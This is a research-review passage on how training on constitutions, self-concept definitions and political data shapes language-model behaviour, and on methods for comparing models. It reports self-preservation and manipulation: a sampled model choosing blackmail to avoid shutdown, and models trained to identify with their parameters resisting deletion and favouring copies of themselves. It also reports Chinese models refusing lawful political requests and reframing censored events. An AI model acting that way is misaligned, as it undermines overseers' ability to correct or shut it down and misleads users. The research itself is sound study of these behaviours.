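The advice data show that training examples don't have to resemble the test to help. In each example, a user faces an ethical problem, and the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The effect therefore depended on the quality of the advice, not just its subject.

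The model's explanations changed too. In one sample from before training on the advice data, the model calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" and then chooses it because a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. In a sample from after the training, the model works through five options, explains why using the engineer's affair against him would be wrong, and accepts the shutdown. Because these samples were selected, we can't tell from them how often the explanations improved.

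In other experiments, the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it, followed by ordinary chat examples. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories, which describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions, to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those themes matter or whether any story about a kind AI would work.

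The documents' benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. This was an easy test of persistence, because the reward favoured the same behaviour as the constitution. Anthropic has used these methods for its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed much else in their training at the same time, so it is unclear how much of those models' improvement came from the methods.

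### Training only a model's description of itself

Anthropic's documents describe what Claude values. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) investigated whether training only a model's description of what it is, not its values, would change its behaviour. They wrote five definitions of "I" for a language model: its parameters, the process currently running, its whole model family, its goal, or its preferences. Each definition said when the "I" would end. For example, if "I" means the model's parameters, it ends when no copy of them exists.

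The researchers fine-tuned five released models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, on 1,200 questions and answers for each definition. They removed every answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. Then they asked the models whether a maintainer should be allowed to delete the parameters, stop the process, retire the family, or replace the goal or preferences.

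On average, models that had learned "I am my parameters" rejected deletion of their parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. In 72 of 75 comparisons across all definitions, models and three measures of protection, the models became more protective of whatever "I" referred to. They usually objected less to changes that affected something else, so they hadn't become more resistant to change in general.

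The models also applied the definitions to situations that the training data hadn't covered. Those that identified with their parameters approved of being shut down in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% if an unrelated model would. Before training, the figures were 47% and 58%. They also approved an extra copy of themselves in 53% of cases, up from 15%, when the copy had no practical use.

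The training data contained no claim that ending is bad. The models must have already had that assumption, perhaps from human writing, in which characters usually try to survive. This would fit the persona selection model, but Hao and Ho didn't test where the assumption came from. They trained each version only once. They also only asked it to choose among options in hypothetical cases, so the results don't show what a model with real control over its parameters would do.

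### What a few conflicting examples can undo

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. One kind of clerk follows a charter and chooses the qualified crew that has made the fewest voyages that year. The other cares only about profit and chooses the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about either charter-following or profit-seeking clerks. After general instruction training, they trained it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same crew. They then tested it on voyages where the two rules led to different crews, and the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average.

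In two further versions, the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the rules disagreed and the answer followed one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew.

| Documents in midtraining | No conflicting examples (%) | 164 examples favour profit (%) | 164 examples favour the charter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 | 77 |
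| About profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

Without conflicting examples, charter documents raised the rate from 37% to 90% and profit documents lowered it to 5%, as hoped. But training on 164 examples that favoured profit cut the rate with charter documents from 90% to 13%. Using about five times as many document tokens, a billion in total, raised it only to 17%.

Only 2% of the examples distinguished between the two motives, and all of those favoured profit. The other 98% fitted both. Suppose a charter-follower picks the cheaper crew by mistake one time in ten and a profit-seeker picks it nine times in ten. Each conflicting example then divides the odds of the charter motive by nine. Two of them turn odds of 9 to 1 in its favour into 9 to 1 against, so Bayes' rule predicts the reversal.

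With no conflicting examples, the charter documents multiplied the odds of a charter choice over a profit choice by about 19 compared with unrelated text. After the 164 profit examples, the documents multiplied those odds by only about 3. If the models' choices had followed Bayes' rule, this factor would have stayed the same.

The profit documents were harder to override. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on the profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% versus 38%). Baines and colleagues nevertheless write that the preference reversed in both directions.

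Midtraining also held up better in another of their experiments, which used Model Spec Midtraining and tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, a Qwen2.5 model behaved badly in 31% of cases with midtraining and 65% without it. The other 98% demonstrated the spec's values, whereas the remaining examples in the shipping experiment were neutral. A few bad examples may do less damage when the rest support the documents.

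### Rules that the model has only read about

Developers hope that principles will guide a model in cases the training examples don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter but left out cases decided by two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The midtraining documents explained all seven. After this midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules missing from the examples in 53% of cases, compared with 19% after unrelated midtraining. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

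Even these gains came partly from demonstrations, because about half of the documents worked through a particular assignment. In an experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and neutral fine-tuning examples, the usual documents raised the share of charter choices from 22% to 65%. Documents that described the charter without working through any cases raised it only to 37%.

The researchers found a similar problem with an invented programming language, Python 4. As models learned from examples that used four of its unusual rules, they less often used four other rules that were in the documents but not in the examples. In a reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning, use of the four rules missing from the examples rose to only about 20%, while use of the four demonstrated rules passed 70%.

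Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, on simple invented tasks, and accept that large developers may have better methods. Their results don't refute Anthropic's, because Kutasov and colleagues' later training agreed with the constitution or at least didn't oppose it. But developers can't easily guarantee such agreement across millions of examples and many reward signals. When Baines and colleagues replaced the neutral fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without reasoning traces, the charter documents made only an 8-percentage-point difference. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when a model learns to reason.

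### Stated reasons and acted-on reasons

One of the two charter-trained GLM models chose the charter's crew in 90% of cases and the other in 13%, but interviewing them would not have revealed this difference. They answered questions about the charter equally well, recited its rules when asked how they would pick a crew, and endorsed following rules over making a profit at about the same rate.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between what models said and what they did. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave answers that fitted it better and blackmailed less often. But those models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents and then had similar chat training, whereas the two GLM models were trained on the same documents and differed only in the later examples. A model's description of its principles may therefore reflect the documents it was trained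 on, while its choices also depend on later training that isn't apparent from the conversation.

A reasoning trace doesn't necessarily close this gap. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, a charter-trained Gemma model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. A principle can therefore appear in an explanation without determining the choice. This isn't evidence of deception, since a model can learn to explain a rule from one set of texts and to choose a crew from another.

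The wording of a question can also change which principles a model reports. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think", even after training on answers that fitted the constitution. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

A better test of a stated reason is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes too. Baines and colleagues varied the price of the charter's crew. The model trained without conflicting examples kept choosing that crew as its price rose, while the model trained with 164 profit examples chose it less often. Price therefore affected the second model's choices, regardless of any rules cited in its explanations.

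The same test would work for ordinary explanations. If an assistant attributes a shop's closure to a rent increase, a researcher can remove the increase from the description and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the mention of the increase probably didn't produce it. None of these experiments measured whether training on principles changes which causes a model gives for such events.

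## Do models from different developers explain politics and people differently?

Most comparisons of models from different countries and companies concern politics. They usually measure how favourably a model describes a person or government, or whether it answers at all. Measuring favourability can miss differences in explanation, since two equally flattering biographies of a president can attribute her rise to different causes, such as her talent or a weak opponent.

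### How models describe political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. Each model answered in each of the United Nations' six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that it supported. The prompt didn't hint that the researchers were interested in opinions. In a new conversation, the same model then rated its description on a scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers collected the answers in late 2024, and newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

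They also had a language model tag each person with the ideas and institutions the person supports or opposes, such as the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. Western models rated people tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively high, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low. Russian models were relatively favourable to people tagged with Russia or the Soviet Union, Marxism and protectionism.

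The researchers also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The people the American models rated much more highly were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated much more highly were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country differed too. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive values more than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively supportive of China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen was relatively supportive of the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu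 builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

### Does a regional difference reflect the creators?

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its data support, since Buyl and colleagues did not aim to identify causes.

The regional averages are hard to compare because they mix languages in different proportions. The three Russian models answered only in Russian and English, so answers in Russian make up half of their average, but little more than a tenth of the Western models' average. If every model rated a Russian leader at 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in every other language, the Russian models would average 0.60 and the Western models about 0.52, even though no model differed from any other. The comparison among American models avoids this problem because they all answered in English.

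The self-ratings are also hard to interpret, because a high rating can mean either that a model wrote a flattering description or that it judges such people generously. Having one independent judge rate all the descriptions would separate these two explanations.

A real difference between developers' models can have many sources. A developer may have collected more text in one language, hired raters with particular views, followed a national law or given the model hidden instructions. Only some of these reflect what the creators believe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resemble xAI's more than they resemble Google's, which would be odd if every difference came from the creators' beliefs.

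### The politics of open training data

Researchers can check the training text of the few models whose developers publish it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
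|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct preference tuning | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in a test on human-labelled news articles.

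Ceron and colleagues then measured positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the training text, the score on each issue was

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 0.5. For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in many wordings, and recorded how consistently a model agreed or disagreed. Across the eight issues, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their own training text.

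This is weaker evidence than it seems, and Ceron and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish a cause. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the pretraining corpora are themselves very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. The scores of Olmo's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its own pretraining text. For another corpus with that average similarity, the correlation with Olmo's scores would have to be at least

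0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77,

even if Olmo had never read a word of it. A high correlation therefore can't identify a model's own corpus as the source of its views.

The developers filtered their corpora differently, yet the corpora lean towards the same side on all eight issues and differ only in how strongly. Quality filters may remove particular people's writing without reversing a corpus's overall position on broad policy questions.

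Olmo's checkpoints also give some idea of when its positions formed. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the post-trained versions, although it answered less consistently. The fine-tuning data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. Post-training may therefore have strengthened positions the base model already had. Olmo is only one family, though, and a developer who wanted different positions could choose different post-training data. Attitudes towards particular countries may also form at a different stage from views on welfare.

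### State media in the training data

A government that doesn't regulate a model's developer can still influence the model by filling the web with text that the developer collects. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for documents that share long runs of words with these articles.

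They found 3.1 million such documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia in the corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

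OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from state-coordinated articles. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of Chinese web pages in general. Their training data therefore probably included such text.

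### Why a text match is not proof of a cause

The developers of OLMo 2 published its training text, so anyone can search it for passages that resemble the model's moral reasoning in different languages. A similar passage may not be the source of that reasoning, because a model can be trained on a text without the text affecting its answers. Tracing an argument to its source is harder than tracing a memorised phrase.

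Suppose a model's answers excuse a white lie in Spanish but condemn the same lie in German, and a search finds thousands of Spanish pages that excuse such lies. The corpus may contain even more Spanish pages that condemn them, but a search for passages resembling the answer won't return those. A fair count would include passages on both sides in both languages. The difference could also come from post-training examples in one of the languages, or from a translation that makes the lie sound worse, so even after a fair count, establishing the cause would require retraining on altered text.

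Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued pretraining separate copies on up to 64,000 Chinese documents each. Each copy received only one kind of document: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages containing neither. The copies then went through standard post-training in English.

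After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave Chinese answers to questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Since all three are in Chinese, the language alone can't explain the stronger effect of scripted news.

The training changed concepts as well as tone. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered no and called China's socialist system a form of democracy that reflects "people's democracy". This is one selected example, but it shows a model picking up a political category from its training text.

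The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model, because it concentrated news at the end of pretraining instead of scattering it through trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely they imitated commercial training.

They therefore also looked for signs of the effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers after translation into a common language, without knowing which language each prompt had used. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. Questions from real users produced a similar pattern when a language model judged the answers.

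The last comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourable to its government the models' answers in its language tended to be, relative to their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ in other ways. For example, some of their languages have little text online, and developers may do less post-training in them.

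These results also suggest that models don't simply reflect their creators. American companies built the commercial models in the study. If one of these models praises the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, the developer's politics are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Refusals in Chinese models

China also regulates what models may write. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also require many services to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events the government had censored on social media or people it had imprisoned.

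When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions. DeepSeek refused about 36%. The five models from outside China refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

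All the models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the only reason for the gap. The two groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or lack of ability can't explain the whole gap either. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect. However, it also came out of a university environment, which could be why it refused less. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but that their comparison can't prove it.

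Comparisons between countries can also depend on one or two models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for others. But there are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

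Their stronger evidence comes from requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. A general tendency to refuse can't explain this, because the activity was the same in all three versions.

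The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise people than requests to help express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media likewise tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise. The models were less selective, also refusing some requests that only criticised the government.

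### Filters on the service and behaviour in the weights

A refusal may come from the model or from the service around it. A company can screen the prompt before it reaches the model or delete the answer afterwards. Such a filter affects only people who use that service, while a refusal learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so copies of the model have it too.

Refusal rates often combine a model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's content checks. Liu and colleagues included requests blocked by a provider's content check in their count of refusals. Pan and Xu tested the models through APIs, so their figures don't cover everything that happens in the companies' apps. In the apps, they also saw whole conversations shut down and deleted.

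The simplest way to separate a model's own behaviour from its service's filtering is to download the weights and run them without the developer's service. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek-R1, not just in its online service. Liu and colleagues also found the difference between Chinese and other settings among models with downloadable weights. These findings rule out a service filter as the only cause. They don't show which stage of training produced the behaviour, though political features inside a model may offer further clues.

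### From refusing to reframing

A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer. Yang and colleagues tested nine models that accept images and have downloadable weights, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models photographs of sensitive subjects or, in some tests, asked about a subject by name. Other language models judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's official account. One answer that advanced this account described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

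The table shows how four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models changed. The last column gives the median length of the answers, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Refusals (%) | Answers with the official account (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

A user who reads about a parade has no reason to look elsewhere, whereas a refusal would have shown them that something was missing. Tests that search for typical refusal phrases would also rate the newer models as less censored.

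The figures don't show that Alibaba set out to replace refusals with official accounts. The newer models write about four times as much, so their answers are more likely to include a sentence that a judge would flag. They may also recognise more of the photographs. In a separate test with outlines of famous images, the models gave the official account only for subjects they could still recognise, so better recognition alone could raise the rate of official accounts. The models also differ in size, and Qwen3.5 has a different design.

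The judgments are uncertain. Three human experts agreed only modestly on which answers advanced the official account (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge models missed more than half of the cases most of the experts flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

### The same scrutiny for Western models

The models from outside China also gave the Chinese government's account more often when prompted in Chinese. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Pixtral gave it in 1.6% of answers to English prompts and 6.4% of answers to Chinese ones, compared with 7.1% and 18.7% for the Chinese models. Across both languages, the Chinese models' rate was 3.2 times as high according to Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, but only about 1.6 times as high according to GPT-5.5 or the human experts. With only two models in the comparison group, the difference between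 the groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Most of this research looks for the influence of one government. All of Pan and Xu's questions concern China, so GPT-4o's lack of refusals reveals little about how it handles subjects that are sensitive in the United States. An equivalent test would cover events on which the American or French government has an official account, score models from all countries against that account, and use judges from several countries. Liu and colleagues' design would suit this test because it can also show whether American models refuse more when a request is set in Washington than in Beijing.

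Western developers also intervene in their models' political output. Waight and colleagues mention two cases. xAI acknowledged that somebody had changed Grok's software in a way that steered it towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users published historically inaccurate ones. Chinese developers must follow a published law on political content, but neither of these companies was acting under one. A user who sees only the answers can't tell whether a law or the company's own decision shaped them.

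### How models explain success and failure

Psychologists who study attribution, the way people assign causes to events, distinguish internal causes from external ones. If a student fails an exam, lack of effort or ability is an internal cause, while a hard exam or bad luck is an external one. *Talent or Luck* (2025) uses this distinction to examine whether language models explain the same outcome differently for people from different demographic groups.

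Such a test can detect bias between groups, which is different from a default explanation. In an invented example, one model attributes 80% of failed exams to lack of effort, whether the student is a man or a woman. Another attributes 40% of men's failures and 60% of women's to lack of effort. Only the second model treats the groups differently, but the first gives this explanation more often overall. A study that reports only the gap between groups would record a gap of zero for the first model and miss this tendency.

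Very little research directly compares how models from different developers explain non-political topics by default. The political studies can't be used for this comparison because they measure praise, agreement or refusal, not the causes a model names. A model that supports generous welfare on a voting-advice questionnaire could still blame one man's unemployment on laziness.

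## How can models be compared by what they write?

A researcher can compare the default explanations of two assistants without access to their training data or parameters, for example by asking both many times why a shop closed and counting the causes each one names. The hard part is making sure that a difference comes from the models and not from how the researcher asked the question or classified the answers.

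### How to set up a fair comparison

Comparing two models requires giving both the same open-ended prompts. "Why did the bakery on my street close?" is more open-ended than "Did online competition kill the bakery?", which suggests a cause. A study also needs many different prompts, because two models that answer differently about bakeries may not differ in the same way about poverty or crime.

Each prompt needs many answers. If two models name rent first in shares p_A and p_B of n answers each, the standard error of the difference is

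√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n).

If the two models' shares are 80% and 70% and each model gives 100 answers, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers from each model, the standard error falls to 3.0 points, and the gap is more than three standard errors.

The hidden instructions and sampling settings have to be the same too. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona. For each persona, they used 35 groups of prompts about other traits, and their automated method found a reliable difference in 34.6 of these groups on average. Someone who didn't know about the instruction could easily conclude that these were two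 different models.

Researchers should test models in several languages and report the results for each language separately, since a model can describe a government more favourably in one language than in another. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that methods for identifying which model wrote a text don't always transfer between languages.

The comparison also needs a null, a measurement of how much two runs of one model differ. One way to get it uses the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If s_AA is the average for two answers from model A, s_BB for two from model B, and s_AB for one from each, the gap between the models is

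s_AA + s_BB − 2s_AB.

This gap is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy. Two batches of answers from one model should give a gap close to zero, and repeating that comparison shows how far from zero the gap can be by chance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured word overlap between answers from five commercial models. The average was 0.660 within a model and 0.499 between models, which gives an average gap of about 0.32.

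### A difference that disappears

Suppose a researcher counts the answers that mention rent as a reason for the bakery's closure and finds that 65% of model A's answers do, compared with 35% of model B's. Model A seems to favour rent as an explanation. The researcher then separates long answers from short ones.

| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are long | 90 | 30 |
| Long answers that mention rent | 70 | 70 |
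| Short answers that mention rent | 20 | 20 |
| All answers that mention rent | 65 | 35 |

When their answers are the same length, the two models mention rent equally often. Model A mentions it more often overall because it writes more long answers, which have room for more causes. If Model B's app had a hidden instruction to be brief, the gap could disappear once both models received the same instructions.

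Real differences in length can be larger than this. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The original's answers averaged 496 tokens, and the copy's averaged 68.

A researcher can ask both models for answers of a fixed length, or record only the first cause each answer names. But if a model writes more because it considers more causes, a length limit would hide a real reasoning habit. Reporting results both with and without the limit is safer.

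### Identifying which model wrote a text

Sun and colleagues measured how much models differ by training a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each model to the same prompts, fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 from each, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, where chance would be 20%. For four sizes of Qwen-2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, where chance would be 25%.

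The sampling method was much harder to detect. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one Llama model had written with two different sampling methods, accuracy was between 50% and 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among five temperatures, accuracy was 37.9%, nearly double the 20% expected from guessing, though they call it only marginally better. This is a good reason to keep the temperature fixed when comparing models.

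To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers changed the five commercial models' answers and retrained it on each changed version.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1 |
| Words in random order | 88.9 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
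| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |

A classifier can tell which model wrote most answers from word choice alone, since its accuracy stays near 89% when the words are in random order. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". The classifier can also identify many answers by their formatting, but it doesn't need to. When the researchers told four smaller models to write plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With a limit of 100 words, it was 93.0%.

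Paraphrasing and translation replace many of the original words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can be told apart partly by meaning. But a paraphrase also keeps the number of points, their order and the level of detail. A one-paragraph summary removes much of this and lowers accuracy to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate expected from guessing. The models therefore probably differ in content, but the test can't separate different ideas from different amounts of detail.

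Image captions offer a better test of content, because the picture fixes the subject but not which details the model mentions. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, found that Claude's captions often described the lighting, while Gemini's often described the camera angle. After the researchers reduced each caption to keywords, a classifier could still tell with 92.9% accuracy which of three models had written it. The keywords may still reflect a model's preferred synonyms, but the result suggests that models mention different things about the same picture.

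Models are harder to tell apart when people decide the content. *Beyond Via* (2026) used a similar classifier on scientific abstracts that models had only polished, and the classifier identified the right model among four about 60% of the time.

High accuracy doesn't show that two models explain things differently. If one model began every answer with "Certainly!" and the other never did, a classifier could be right every time even if both gave identical explanations. And a large difference in default explanations might hardly help a classifier. If the only difference is how often two models name a certain cause, the best possible accuracy on a single answer is

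½(1 + |p_A − p_B|).

Suppose one model names rent as a cause in 80% of its answers and another does so in 60%. Given equal numbers of answers from each, a classifier that looks only at whether an answer names rent can identify the model correctly only 60% of the time. Classifiers can show that models differ, but to compare their explanations, a researcher still has to count how often each model names each cause.

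Sun and colleagues also used classifiers to test what a student model inherits from its teacher. They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. Only the teachers' answers differed, so they must have caused the difference between the students. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy on those two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

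### Finding the reasoning behaviours that distinguish two models

A neural classifier doesn't explain its decisions, and a fixed list of habits, such as the four from the Countdown study, can miss behaviours that nobody thought to include. The method in *Your thoughts tell who you are* has a language model write the list:

1. The annotator, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reads two models' reasoning traces for the same question and lists behaviours that distinguish them.
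2. It marks these behaviours in traces for other questions.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the marks which model wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the annotator reads that pair and adds behaviours to the list.

The process stops when the list hasn't changed for 20 rounds or when it reaches a limit on the number of examples. The researchers gave the models code names such as "Omelet" so that the annotator couldn't rely on prior information about them.

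They compared 12 open models on mathematics, science and code. Accuracy was 80% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialism. For models of different sizes, the method was on average 11.7% more accurate than one using the four fixed habits.

The models differed in how often they wrote a program to solve a mathematics problem. Seed-Coder, whose reasoning training used only code, did this in 20% of problems. Qwen3-8B used code in 2%, and only to read diagrams that the problem gave as code. This looks like a habit carried over from training on code, but the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers accept that they haven't shown what causes such differences.

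The researchers tested whether changing the behaviours changes performance. They first identified which behaviours were more common in correct answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Checking whether a method applies was one of these, while repeatedly evaluating the same information was more common in wrong answers. They couldn't just tell a model to reason differently, because the models couldn't even follow an instruction to start their reasoning with a particular sentence. Instead, they had each model summarise its reasoning trace, add or remove steps, expand the edited summary into a new trace and answer from that.

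Expanding edited summaries into traces raised the accuracy of three small Qwen3 models by 3.3% to 5.7%. Traces expanded from unedited summaries did worse, so summarising alone doesn't explain the gain. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B. Summarising reduced its accuracy so much that even its edited traces did worse than the originals. The edits changed several behaviours at once and let the model work on the problem again, so the test doesn't show which behaviour helped.

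### Conflicts between values

Models that all endorse honesty and kindness may choose differently when a request puts the two in conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

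The researchers took values from a list of 3,307 that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations, and had models write requests that set two values against each other. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 6 (strongly favouring a value) to 0 (strongly opposing it), then placed each model's answer on that scale.

At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests. Many of these disagreements could be due to chance, because 12 models form 66 pairs. If each pair had a 2% chance of disagreeing that much through random variation, and the pairs were independent, 74% of requests would show at least one such disagreement. The pairs aren't independent, but the calculation shows why this test also needs a null.

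On requests where models disagreed strongly, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, alignment data and the developers' written specifications may explain these differences between developers, but they didn't test any of these causes. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same developer differed widely.

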